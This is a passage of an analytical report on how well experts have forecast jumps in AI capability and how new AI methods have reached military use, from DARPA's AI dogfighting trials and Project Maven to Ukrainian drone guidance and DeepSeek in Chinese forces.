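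AI models differ by task in the same way. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better on a programming benchmark than their general capability would suggest, but worse on a benchmark that tests identifying where photographs were taken. An armed force that uses AI for thousands of tasks may see fairly steady improvement overall. But it buys most equipment for particular tasks, and a buyer choosing a system to locate photographs has to plan for jumps in that skill even when the general capability index is rising steadily.

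## Forecasting records: which jumps were foreseen

Buyers would plan better with some warning of jumps, and dated forecasts show how often experts have given it. In the best-documented cases, forecasters missed the jump but predicted the progress after it fairly well.

### Go before AlphaGo

Few people recorded dated forecasts about Go. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who wrote the Go program Crazy Stone, told *Wired* that programs might need ten more years to beat the best players without a handicap, though he said he did not like making predictions. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol less than two years later. Silver, Huang and colleagues wrote that people had expected to wait at least another decade for such a win. But they named no forecasters, and because they had built AlphaGo, they had a reason to stress how surprising its success was.

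Coulom's guess of ten years was sensible given the trend, but the trend then broke. The version of AlphaGo that beat Lee was about 1,800 Elo points stronger than Crazy Stone had been in 2015. At the earlier pace of about 200 points a year, that improvement would have taken nine years.

### The MATH benchmark

Much better records exist for MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor whose group had created the benchmark, commissioned forecasts through Hypermind, a site that pays professional forecasters according to their accuracy. At the time, the best AI system solved 6.9 percent of the problems. The forecasters expected 12.7 percent by June 30, 2022, but the best score by that date was 50.3 percent, according to Steinhardt's *AI forecasting one year in* (2022). They had not expected a score above 50 percent until 2025.

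Google published the result, from a model called Minerva, on the day the question closed. If the question had closed a day earlier, the best score would have been about 7 percent and the forecast would have looked slightly too high. When a measure moves in jumps, a forecaster's record can depend heavily on the closing date.

Hypermind's software does not explain the miss, although it limited how widely forecasters could spread their estimates and so made some of them look more confident than they were. Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a good record, which worked without any such limit. Samotsvety gave only about a 25 percent chance that the 2026 score would be higher than the one already reached in 2022. Steinhardt himself had found the Hypermind forecasts surprisingly optimistic.

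The forecasters struggled mainly because the necessary methods were not yet public. Wei, Wang and colleagues published chain-of-thought prompting a few months after the contest opened. Minerva combined step-by-step reasoning with extra training on about 26 billion tokens of mathematical text, so both method and data changed.

Forecasters also underestimated progress on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams. They expected a top score of 57.1 percent, and the best system scored about 68. But they overestimated progress on a test of recognising pictures altered to fool the program, so a planner could not have corrected all these forecasts by simply raising them.

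Forecasts for the next year were much better. In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023, which he scored in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023). The MATH result, 69.6 percent, fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and the MMLU result fell at the 66th. The combined forecast of users of Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did slightly better. Two questions are too few to establish anyone's skill, but Steinhardt had also recorded his reasoning, and most of the improvements he listed occurred.

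Steinhardt did not foresee one small change. The team that set the new MATH record briefly trained GPT-4 on its own correct solutions, intending only to make it lay out the steps in a standard format. Steinhardt thinks this training probably also made the model more accurate, accounting for roughly 8 of the 18 points gained.

### A gold medal in 2025

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people when an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school mathematicians. Some of the forecasters were experts in fields such as AI, and others were superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records on many kinds of questions. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters had given this a 2.3 percent chance, and experts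 8.6 percent.

One such miss is weak evidence of poor forecasting, since events correctly given a 2.3 percent chance should happen about once in 43 times. But the same people also gave low probabilities to the scores that AI systems reached on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, a reading test. Across the four questions, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 percent, and experts gave them 24.6 percent. Better language models contributed to all four outcomes, so these misses are weaker evidence than four independent ones would be.

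Part of the superforecasters' error was easy to avoid. In the tournament's first stage, they gave only a 5 percent chance that the best MATH score would exceed 55 percent in 2024. Steinhardt attributes this low estimate to their failure to account for Minerva, which Google published at about the time they were forecasting. Before asking a panel what a new method might do, a planner should make sure its members know about the newest existing one.

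The tournament's participants overestimated progress in some technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and experts expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

### Three problems on a programming test

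In a more recent miss, AI experts underestimated progress on hard programming problems, though the error is less serious than it looks. *LiveCodeBench Pro* is a benchmark of programming contest problems. The paper that introduced it reports that the best model solved none of the hard ones without outside tools. In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of AI experts to predict the best score on those hard problems. The median expert expected 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent after the survey closed, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

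The benchmark's operators keep replacing the problems, so later models may score lower on newer sets. But the question asks for the best score, so its answer can no longer be below 33 percent. A more serious reservation, raised in a reader's comment, is that the set GPT-5.2 was tested on had only 15 hard problems. It solved five, and a score of 14 percent would have meant solving two. If the 15 were a random sample of hard problems, five correct answers would be consistent with a true success rate of about 12 to 62 percent.

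According to the same comment, the four best earlier models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. GPT-5.2 therefore added two problems to the total that AI systems had solved. The experts probably underestimated progress, but by less than the two percentages suggest.

### A survey taken as reasoning models arrived

The AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked 421 people to forecast 2025. Most had some professional or academic experience of AI, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives these results:

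| Measure | Value after o3 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research (human experts = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairs to real software | 71.7 percent | 88 percent | 80.9 percent |
| Cybench, hacking contests | 35 percent | 62 percent | 82 percent |
| OSWorld, everyday computer tasks | 24.5 percent | 60 percent | 72.6 percent |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 24 percent | 40 percent | 40.7 percent |
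| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The FrontierMath forecast was almost exact, but OpenAI's o3 had raised the best score from 2 to 24 percent at about the time the survey opened. More than half of the year's rise had therefore already happened, and forecasters could see which method had caused it. Their success is good evidence that people can predict how much progress a new method will bring in its first year, but it doesn't mean they can predict the method's arrival.

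The largest forecasting error was about money. The starting figure was out of date, but the threefold growth that the bolder forecasters assumed would have given only $19.2 billion even from the correct figure of about $6.4 billion.

### Forecasts that ran ahead of events

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, erred in the other direction. It describes AI systems taking over AI research and becoming far more capable than people during 2027. Its creators made many numerical predictions and scored the first batch in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). They estimate that overall progress in 2025 was about 65 percent as fast as in the scenario.

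In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025. The actual best score rose to 74.5 percent, about a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI reported in 2026 that many of the problems models kept failing had faulty tests, which may explain part of the shortfall. OpenAI's revenue was slightly higher than predicted, and its valuation was lower.

The overall figure of 65 percent depends on debatable choices. Averaging the individual predictions instead of the categories gives 75 percent, but nearly half of those predictions concern compute. The length of the software tasks that AI systems can complete grew at 104 percent of the pace the forecasting model implied, but at 66 percent of the pace in the published graph, which contained an error.

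Readers also took the scenario for a firmer forecast than it was. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains that Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, considered 2027 the single most likely year, but that his median had already moved to 2028 by publication. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) predicted fully automated programming three to five years later than the group's earlier model had.

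Other forecast dates have also moved later. In early 2024, Metaculus users expected "weakly general" AI, which the site defines by a short list of tests, in about 2026. By July 2026, they expected it in August 2028. The change means that forecasters think their earlier estimate was too optimistic, although it is not yet a miss. Some individual predictions did fail. *2025 in AI predictions* records one that gave a 60 percent chance that an OpenAI reasoning model would solve a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics during 2025, and none did.

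The same forecaster can expect some developments too early and others too late. In a 2021 essay about the following five years, Kokotajlo expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025. Both happened in late 2022. Forecasts of dates for sweeping change have more often been too early, and forecasts of scores on tests with definite answers have more often been too low. Forecasts of revenue and of SWE-bench Verified scores are exceptions.

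### Why method changes are hard to forecast

Forecasters have few past cases to learn from. Erdil and Sevilla looked for lasting changes of pace in 25 series of video-game records, each with at least 50 improvements. Only a few of the series contained one and none appeared to contain two, so there was too little data to test any model of such changes. The problem is worse for their AI benchmarks, which had far shorter records.

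AI companies also have information that forecasters lack. One participant in both the Hypermind contest and the 2022 tournament declined to forecast MMLU because he had known GPT-4's result for months before the public did. The AI Futures Project could not establish whether any company had trained a model with more compute than GPT-4.5 used, although outsiders can estimate compute more easily than they can learn about a new training method. Even when outsiders learn of a method early, small tests may mislead them because some gains appear only at large scale.

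A subtler difficulty is that a trend already includes past breakthroughs. Suppose a score gains 6 points every year from steady work, plus 12 points for each breakthrough, and breakthroughs happen on average once every three years. The long-run average is 10 points a year, so a forecaster who extrapolates will expect 30 points over the next three years. The actual gain will be 18 points with no breakthrough, 30 with one and 42 with two. If breakthroughs come at random, there is about a 37 percent chance of none and a 26 percent chance of two or more, so the forecast will be wrong by at least 12 points almost two times in three, even though the forecaster knows the average exactly.

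Adding an allowance for breakthroughs to such a trend would count them twice. Planners need a wider range around the trend instead. Because the forecast depends on continued breakthroughs, a few years without one would put progress below it.

### What each forecasting tool has caught

Extending the current trend is the simplest forecasting method and surprisingly hard to beat. On the 38 questions from the 2022 tournament whose answers are known, individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, which assumed either that nothing would change or that the current trend would continue. This is partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. On Cybench, some forecasters went wrong because they ignored the trend and reasoned from how hard the tasks looked.

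Extrapolation fails when there is hardly any trend to extend, as with MATH in 2021. A reader of Steinhardt's first review suggested looking instead at how fast scores had risen on other benchmarks soon after their introduction. On LAMBADA, where models predict the last word of a passage, the best score rose from 7.3 to 49 percent within a year, almost exactly what happened later on MATH. The reader chose that example with hindsight, but a collection of such histories would have justified a much wider forecast range.

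A statistical model can also estimate the size of the next improvement. Erdil and Sevilla withheld the last improvement on each of 254 benchmarks and used a model to predict it. The model's average error was 10.6 percent, compared with 16.9 percent for assuming no change. This comparison favors the model because every withheld result was an improvement, so assuming no change was always wrong.

In the tournament, the median of all forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts, although it still did not beat extrapolation. Experts also gave higher probabilities than superforecasters to the AI progress that occurred. But the median doesn't show how much forecasters disagree. The median expert expected AI to score 33 percent on the hard LiveCodeBench Pro problems by 2030, while a quarter of the superforecasters expected at least 60 percent. Planners who want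 to guard against surprise can learn more from the highest quarter of a panel's forecasts than from the median.

Snell and colleagues give small models extra training on a task, which can reveal a threshold before ordinary models cross it. They tested this technique on abilities that larger models were already known to have, which is easier than giving a warning in advance. The technique also requires an existing task and training method, so it could not have helped someone foresee reasoning training if they had not already thought of it.

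Watching for replication has the best record, although it works only after the first success. If independent groups soon match a surprising result, the advance is probably real. AlexNet and o1 passed this test within about a year and capsule networks never did, so a planner who waited for replication would have been right about all three. A few months' delay does little harm to a buyer whose purchases take years, provided that someone is watching and the buyer can still change its plans. Watching for replication would fail where rivals keep their results secret.

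### A base-rate estimate

A base rate is the frequency of an event in the past, and it can give the chance of a major method change without saying which one or when. For language models, one defensible list for the twelve years from 2013 to 2024 has three entries: the transformer, Chinchilla's rule for dividing compute, and reasoning training. Three changes in twelve years is a rate of 0.25 a year. If they occur independently and the rate stays constant, the chance of at least one in t years is

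P = 1 − e<sup>−0.25t</sup>

because e<sup>−0.25t</sup> is the chance of none. Over seven years the exponent is −1.75, the chance of none is about 17 percent, and the chance of at least one is about 83 percent.

The answer depends greatly on what the forecaster counts:

| Changes counted from 2013 to 2024 | Number | Chance of at least one in seven years |
|---|---|---|
| The transformer only | 1 | 44 percent |
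| Also Chinchilla's rule | 2 | 69 percent |
| Also reasoning training | 3 | 83 percent |
| Also AlphaGo, AlphaFold 2 and chain-of-thought prompting | 6 | 97 percent |

The chance also depends on the period counted. Starting in 2017, when the transformer was introduced, leaves three changes in eight years and raises the chance from 83 to 93 percent. Starting there is a common error, since people tend to begin a history with its first exciting event.

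Even with an agreed list, three events are too few to estimate the rate precisely. When three random events are observed, the standard 95 percent range for the expected number is about 0.6 to 8.8, so the chance of at least one event over seven years could be anywhere from 30 to 99 percent. The rate may also be rising as more people work on AI and AI systems do more of the research, or falling as the easier discoveries run out.

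A buyer cares mainly about changes that affect a particular task. If only one major change in three would displace the method inside a given product, the relevant rate falls to 0.083 a year and the chance over seven years to 44 percent. For a jump equal to a century of progress in a single technological trend, AI Impacts' figure of 0.1 percent a year gives a chance of 0.7 percent over seven years. These estimates differ because they cover different events, so a planner has to decide which event matters before using any of them. For most equipment with AI inside, that event is a better method replacing the one the buyer has specified, and a roughly even chance over seven years seems a more sensible starting point than either extreme.

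### Expectations for 2030 and the newest forecasts

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* does not try to predict breakthroughs. It says that data, chips, capital and energy may become harder to obtain after 2030, but that researchers may "discover new approaches that sidestep current bottlenecks". It says which of these will matter more is highly uncertain. Computer Weekly quotes the report as saying that AI's effects "depend on unpredictable technical breakthroughs".

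The report includes four scenarios for 2030 from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, and treats all of them as plausible. In the slowest, progress stalls, possibly because nobody makes a major algorithmic breakthrough, much as the speed of passenger aircraft levelled off at about 500 knots. In the fastest, significant breakthroughs add to growing compute and AI's own contribution to research, and AI systems match or surpass people at most intellectual work. The historical parallel is DNA sequencing, which improved faster than exponentially as new techniques replaced old ones. New methods are therefore one of the main differences between the slowest and fastest scenarios.

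It also estimates that better methods reduce the compute needed for a given result by a factor of two to six a year, and that at the upper end of that range, models could reach equal capability with 10 to 100 times less compute by 2030. The 2030 estimate seems too low, since a factor of six a year compounds to about 1,300 over four years. Yearly factors of two and three give 16 and 81, which are within the estimated range. The paper advises preparing for several scenarios and monitoring performance on real tasks, the rate of algorithmic innovation and any new kinds of ability.

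Forecasters have had to revise quickly in 2026. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) describes its writer's January forecast of the length of software task that AI systems could complete that year, which already looked too cautious by early March. In August, the AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shortened the group's timelines slightly. Its next update, cited in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), followed in November with the title "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems improve AI systems faster and faster. Eleven months before the November update, the group had postponed its date for fully automated programming by three to five years.

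## Military systems: what method changes have altered so far

A planner who correctly forecasts a new method still has to guess how long it will take to reach military units. Armed forces have tried new AI methods in fighter aircraft, targeting software, drones and cyber operations, at stages ranging from laboratory tests to daily use in combat. The fullest public record is for fighter aircraft. An AI program beat an experienced pilot in a simulator in 2020, and six years later its successors were still flying only in tests.

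### The AlphaDogfight Trials

In 2019 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, chose eight teams to write software for simulated dogfights (close-range fights between two aircraft). The teams ranged from large contractors to a four-person firm and had less than a year to write the software, according to DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020). In August 2020 the winning program, from a small company called Heron Systems, beat an F-16 pilot five fights to none.

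The best programs learned by reinforcement learning. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes the version that the organisers used to build practice opponents for the teams. A new program fights a group of saved copies of earlier programs and meets the stronger copies more often. Once it wins often enough, the software adds a copy of it to the group and training continues. AlphaGo's policy network had improved in much the same way four years before the trials.

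Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021) describe Lockheed Martin's runner-up system in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*. They trained three networks separately. One manoeuvred for a position behind the opponent, and the other two concentrated on shooting, one of them more cautiously. A fourth network chose among the three ten times a second. Most of the techniques already existed, and the hardware was modest. On a rented server with eight graphics chips, the fourth network took up to a week to train and the others up to a month.

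Reinforcement learning was a real change from the hand-written rules that many earlier dogfighting programs followed, but the trials do not show how much it added. An earlier program, built with a different technique, had already beaten a graduate of the Air Force's weapons school in another simulator, according to Pope and colleagues. Nobody published a series of scores that could be used to estimate how many years of progress Heron's win represented. The amount of practice also contributed, since Heron's program learned from billions of simulated dogfights, according to Aviation Week's *DARPA*.

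The rules also suited a computer. A program did damage by keeping the opponent within a narrow cone ahead of its aircraft's nose, at a range of 500 to 3,000 feet, and didn't have to fire simulated bullets. It also received the opponent's position, speed and heading without sensor error. Heron's program used this precision for head-on gun attacks as the two aircraft first met, and the pilot survived these early passes only in the fifth fight. DeMay and colleagues list the perfect information among the contest's unrealistic features.

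Even moving the software to another computer could change the result. Pope and colleagues found that the same network, given the same inputs, produced slightly different outputs on different graphics chips. The differences were only about a millionth, but the program issued 50 commands a second, and the differences sometimes accumulated enough to turn a win into a loss. To address this, the team cut off the last digits of the network's inputs and outputs. Anyone who trains a program in a data centre and runs it on an aircraft's own computer could have the same problem.

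### From the simulator to real aircraft

| Step | Date | Time since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| The eight teams start work | September 2019 | |
| A program beats a pilot in the simulator | August 2020 | 11 months |
| AI first controls the X-62A in flight | December 2022 | 28 months |
| The X-62A fights a crewed F-16 | September 2023 | 9 months |
| AI intercepts a real aircraft using an onboard sensor | April 2026 | 31 months |
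| AI flies a modified standard F-16 | July 2026 | 3 months |

Engineers rebuilt the X-62A, a two-seat F-16, to imitate other aircraft and accept commands from experimental software. DARPA had planned to test the software on small drones first, but the X-62A let it skip that stage and save a year or more, according to DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). Four organisations supplied software for the first flights, including Shield AI, which had bought Heron Systems in 2021 (Janes, 2021).

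The first flights revealed no major problems, though the programs behaved somewhat differently than they had in simulation. Engineers could correct such differences quickly. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory, engineers switched the aircraft from one program to another in minutes, and in several cases pilots finished tests of two research projects within hours of each other.

The work around the programs was much larger. Kohler (2024) reports in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* that the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 flights, or nearly 5,000 lines per flight. Aviation authorities had traditionally kept machine learning out of such software because they considered it too risky. The team therefore had to find ways to train and test the programs to avoid collisions, stay within the aircraft's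 limits and obey the rules of combat training, almost none of which the simulator had required.

In September 2023 the AI-flown X-62A flew against a crewed F-16, coming within 2,000 feet of it at 1,200 miles per hour. Safety pilots aboard never had to take over during the dogfights. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024) reports that the Pentagon did not tell reporters who won. Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, had said a few months earlier that AI "wins routinely with the way they structured the test", but it is unclear how well it would do in a different test.

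Kendall attributed the advantage to speed, saying that the best pilot needs a few tenths of a second to act and a computer a microsecond. The 2020 programs were slower than that. Lockheed Martin's issued a command every 20 milliseconds, still ten times faster than a person. But a quick reaction helps only if the program has its opponent's location, and the simulator had supplied that perfectly.

AI on the X-62A did not intercept a real aircraft using live data from an onboard infrared sensor until April 2026 (Kohler, *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*), more than five and a half years after Heron's win. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 intercepts of a jet trainer in eight flights. The announcement does not give the number of failed attempts or mention any effort by the trainer to hide or to deceive the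 sensor.

Changing the AI is now by far the fastest part of testing it on a military aircraft. In missile-evasion tests that Lockheed Martin announced in February 2026, engineers revised the software and loaded it into the X-62A within hours, according to The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026). Preparing an aircraft takes much longer. DARPA and the Air Force have fitted several standard F-16s with a kit that connects AI to the controls and sensors without altering the jet's core software. Ground tests and simulation for this project date back to 2024, according to Smith's *AI Agent Flies Modified F-16 in DARPA, Air Force VENOM Test* (2026). Ordinary flights to check the modified jets began in June 2026, and AI first took control in July.

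None of these aircraft is a fielded weapon, and the method that won in 2020 has not yet replaced anything in air combat. A pilot still sits in the cockpit, and DARPA (2026) says that many hard questions remain about how far such software can be trusted in real combat, especially beyond visual range, where pilots fight using sensors and long-range missiles. Kendall did say that the trials' success contributed to his decision to go ahead with a fleet of uncrewed jets that will accompany piloted fighters. But The Aviationist expects the first of those jets to do simpler tasks, such as flying set patrol routes and releasing weapons on command, and expects autonomous missile evasion only in a later generation.

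### Project Maven

In targeting, by contrast, militaries have used AI for years. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to find objects such as vehicles in drone video, because it was collecting far more video than analysts could watch. The project used convolutional networks, which AlexNet had made standard in image recognition five years earlier. Such a detector learns from images in which people have marked each object, so its quality depends heavily on whether those images resemble the place where it will be used.

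Bloomberg's *AI Warfare Is Already Here* (Manson, 2024) reported early results in which soldiers of an American army corps correctly identified a tank 84 percent of the time. Maven did so about 60 percent of the time, and its accuracy could fall below 30 percent in snow. A better network cannot fully make up for a shortage of pictures of tanks in snow, so some of Maven's later improvement probably came from data rather than a change in method.

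Maven then grew from a detector into a system that also shows reports from satellites, radar and other sources on one screen and helps staff match targets with weapons. Probasco (2024) found in *Building the Tech Coalition*, a Georgetown University study, that the same corps could run its targeting with about 20 people, compared with some 2,000 for a similar operation in the 2003 Iraq war. The corps developed this way of working over several years of exercises, largely before language models were added to the system. Most of the reduction in staff must therefore have come from connected data, ordinary software and practice.

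Detectors can mark a truck in a picture, but language models brought the ability to read a pile of reports, summarise what they say about the truck and suggest how urgent it is. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) report in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that commanders used Anthropic's Claude through Maven to generate and rank roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 American campaign against Iran. They put the pace at more than twice that of the opening of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and count 13,000 strikes in 38 days.

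This is the clearest case of a recent AI method in large-scale military use, but it is poor evidence of how much the method contributed. The 2003 and 2026 campaigns also differed in aircraft, weapons, intelligence and enemy. Nobody has published a comparison of Maven with and without Claude, and a count of targets does not measure how many were correct.

Faster targeting also moves the bottleneck from finding targets to checking them. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. If an officer needs half an hour to check each one properly, checking them all takes 500 hours, enough to occupy about 21 officers around the clock. An armed force with fewer qualified people must either leave targets waiting or check them less carefully. Kane and Chaudhry worry about less careful checking, because people tend to defer to a fluent recommendation that comes with precise coordinates. They cite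 a test in which leading models gave false answers to 27 to 85 percent of short factual questions. The test dates from 2025 and newer models may do better, but an officer under time pressure would have little chance to notice the errors that remain.

### Drone guidance in Ukraine

Terminal guidance for small attack drones in Ukraine is a narrower change with a clearer effect. A pilot usually steers such a drone by watching video from its camera. As the drone descends towards its target, hills and buildings can block the radio link, and enemy jamming grows stronger, so the pilot often loses control in the last few hundred metres. With terminal guidance, the pilot marks the target while the link still works. Software on the drone then finds it in each new frame of video and steers towards it without further help.

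Bondar (2025), in a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, estimated that guidance of this kind raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 percent to about 70–80 percent. At the midpoints of those ranges, a unit would need an average of about 1.3 drones per hit instead of 6.7. One would expect such a gain from fixing a single weak part, since the airframe, explosive and pilot were already good enough. However, the figures do not come from a controlled trial, and jamming, weather and the choice of target all affect them.

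The basic idea is also old, as missiles have followed a target's image since the 1970s. Much of the change came from better hardware, because chips able to run image recognition became cheap and light enough for disposable drones.

By early 2025, Ukrainian units were using a drone called Bumblebee that could complete an attack on its own, and by that spring it had flown more than 1,000 combat missions, according to *Constraint Breeds Lethality* (Ruzic, 2026), an article in a US Army War College journal. Software developers work close to the units and send out updates during the fighting. New commercial equipment can enter combat within weeks through a government programme called Brave1. Little is lost when a cheap, uncrewed drone fails, so it is far easier to test a new version on one than on a crewed fighter.

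Ruzic also describes fast improvement on the Russian side. The Lancet, an attack drone that costs about $30,000 to $35,000, uses chips from the American company Nvidia for automatic targeting, and its makers respond to operators' complaints within weeks. But the upgrades he lists are mainly better antennas, stronger warheads and clearer video. These are evidence that the manufacturer works quickly, but only weak evidence that new AI methods are valuable. The 77.7 percent hit rate he gives for the Lancet is Russia's own claim.

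Fast updates matter because the enemy is adapting too. If Russian units learn to confuse the tracking software with smoke or decoys, its hit rate falls even though the software has not changed. Unlike a civilian benchmark score, which stays valid until the questions leak, a military score can become outdated as soon as the other side has seen the weapon a few times.

### DeepSeek in the Chinese armed forces

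In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that anyone could download. In February, the state-owned Chinese arms maker Norinco showed a self-driving vehicle that supports troops and, according to the company, relies on DeepSeek's technology. By March, Chinese military hospitals were using R1 to suggest treatments, according to the *South China Morning Post*.

Reuters (2025), in *Robot Dogs and AI Drone Swarms*, found a dozen procurement notices from the Chinese armed forces that mentioned DeepSeek and one that mentioned Qwen, a rival model from Alibaba. Reuters could not establish whether China had built or deployed everything in the documents. It also cited researchers at Xi'an Technological University, who claimed that a DeepSeek-based system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, work that would take military planners 48 hours. The claim is only about speed,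 and judgements about a battle have no known correct answers against which to check the assessments.

Even so, hospitals were using R1 within two months of its release, and no one in the armed forces had to train it. But the new training method was only one of R1's attractions. It was also free, Chinese, and able to run on an organisation's own computers without sending data outside. The procurement notices don't show which of these attractions mattered most to the buyers.

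### A simulated attack on a computer network

Cyber operations need no new vehicle or weapon, so a more capable model can reach users almost at once. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps. At the start of 2026 models typically stopped partway, but during the year the best began to complete the attack in some attempts.

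Such a change can look sudden because small improvements at each step compound over a long chain. If a model gets each of 32 independent steps right 90 percent of the time, it completes the attack in about 3 percent of attempts. At 97 percent per step, it completes about 38 percent. Better training, a better harness or other improvements could produce that difference, and the developers have not disclosed what caused the gain. The institute found that models also got further when it let them use more compute per attempt, so a new method may not be the whole explanation.

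The simulated network had no defenders watching for intruders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. A real attacker who succeeds in a third of attempts may be discovered during a failed one. The result is still worrying for owners of poorly defended networks, which resemble the simulation more closely than a military headquarters' network does.

### The case for decisive surprise

The cases so far include large gains, but no country has yet won a war because of one. *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, a 2025 paper by Mitre and Predd of the research organisation RAND, lists "wonder weapons" as its first problem, meaning a sudden breakthrough that would give one country a decisive military advantage. One example is a cyberattack so effective that the victim can't retaliate. Mitre and Predd argue that governments should prepare for the possibility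 of such a breakthrough, but they don't claim that it is likely.

*AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, explains why a small lead in planning ability might be enough to change an outcome. Some plans contain traps, which are moves that look good until their consequences appear many moves later. Suppose rearranging supplies in a certain way leads to disaster only at the eighth step. A planner who can see seven steps ahead will fall into the trap, while one who can see nine will avoid it and may set it for others. Improving from seven steps to nine therefore changes the outcome, although improving from three to six would not have.

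This is the same kind of threshold effect as in long chains of steps, and it certainly exists in chess. It should be weaker in war, because each prediction is uncertain. A planner who predicts each step correctly 90 percent of the time will get eight steps in a row right only 43 percent of the time. Pruet and colleagues allow for this by defining planning depth as the depth a system can reach under realistic noise, but that noise may limit both sides to a few steps, however good their computers are.

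They also observe that abilities such as mathematics, programming and writing tend to improve together, so the first group to cross one threshold may be the first to cross many. Its lead would then cover more abilities but not necessarily last longer, since the median lead on Epoch AI's index of capabilities has been about seven weeks.

In another of their examples, AI speeds up progress in undersea sensing tenfold from 2030. By 2040 the field would have made a century's worth of progress at the old pace, and submarines now on order might no longer be able to hide. The calculation is correct, but the tenfold speed-up is an assumption, and a country would still have to build the sensors and spread them across an ocean.

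The belief that a decisive surprise is coming could itself be dangerous. Pruet and colleagues compare two scenarios in which one country is permanently behind in AI. If the leader's advantage grows gradually, the weaker country loses more by attacking than by waiting, but if the weaker country expects to become helpless overnight, it has a reason to strike first, even if that expectation is wrong.

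### The case for adoption and copying

*The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), by the political scientist Michael Horowitz, gives the main argument against decisive surprise. Horowitz argues that to benefit from a military innovation, a country must be able to afford it and its armed forces must be able to reorganise to use it. The country that invents it often fails to reorganise. Britain built the first aircraft carriers, for instance, but the American and Japanese navies did far more to develop a way of fighting centred on them.

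Former US Navy Secretary Richard Danzig told Pruet and colleagues much the same about AI, saying that its military effect depends mainly on "the assimilation process". Kane and Chaudhry argue that competition depends on how broadly a force integrates an ability, not on who fields the most advanced system first. They note that the Pentagon missed its own July 2026 deadline for demonstrating its priority AI projects, although it had access to some of the world's best models. Ruzic goes further, claiming that Russia's shortages forced it to make better choices than the West. His evidence is weak because he compares a cheap attack drone with expensive surveillance aircraft that do a different job. His argument that slow institutions can waste good technology is stronger.

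Copying shortens any lead that remains. Epoch AI estimates that the best open models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed ones by about four months. A simple calculation shows how this interacts with adoption. If the follower gets an equivalent model d months after the leader, and the two forces need F and L months to put it to use, the leader's advantage lasts

d + F − L

months. With d at 4 and both forces needing 24 months, the leader is ahead for four months. If the leader needs only 6 months, its advantage lasts 22. If the leader needs 30 and the follower 12, the follower is ahead by 14 months despite having received the model later. When adoption takes years, differences in adoption therefore matter much more than a four-month difference in access.

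The four-month estimate is an average over many tests, and particular skills can take longer to copy. Some cheap and open models still scored only a few percent on ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games weeks after the leading models had nearly perfect scores. A rival might never copy a model trained on secret sonar recordings, because it couldn't download the model or the recordings.

By this calculation, surprise is most plausible in cyber operations, where L and F may both be a matter of days. Almost all the advantage then comes from d, and an attacker can do great damage in four months. Such a surprise is hard to imagine in air combat, given the record of the X-62A, at least while a new program needs years of flight testing before anyone will rely on it.

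### HMS Dreadnought

The British battleship HMS *Dreadnought*, which entered service in December 1906, is a well-known precedent for a sudden military lead. Earlier battleships usually carried four heavy guns and many lighter ones. *Dreadnought* carried ten heavy guns of an existing type, eight of which could fire to the same side, and its turbine engines made it about three knots faster than its predecessors. It cost only about a tenth more than the last of the older British battleships. The turbines were new to battleships, but its designers had otherwise mainly rearranged familiar parts.

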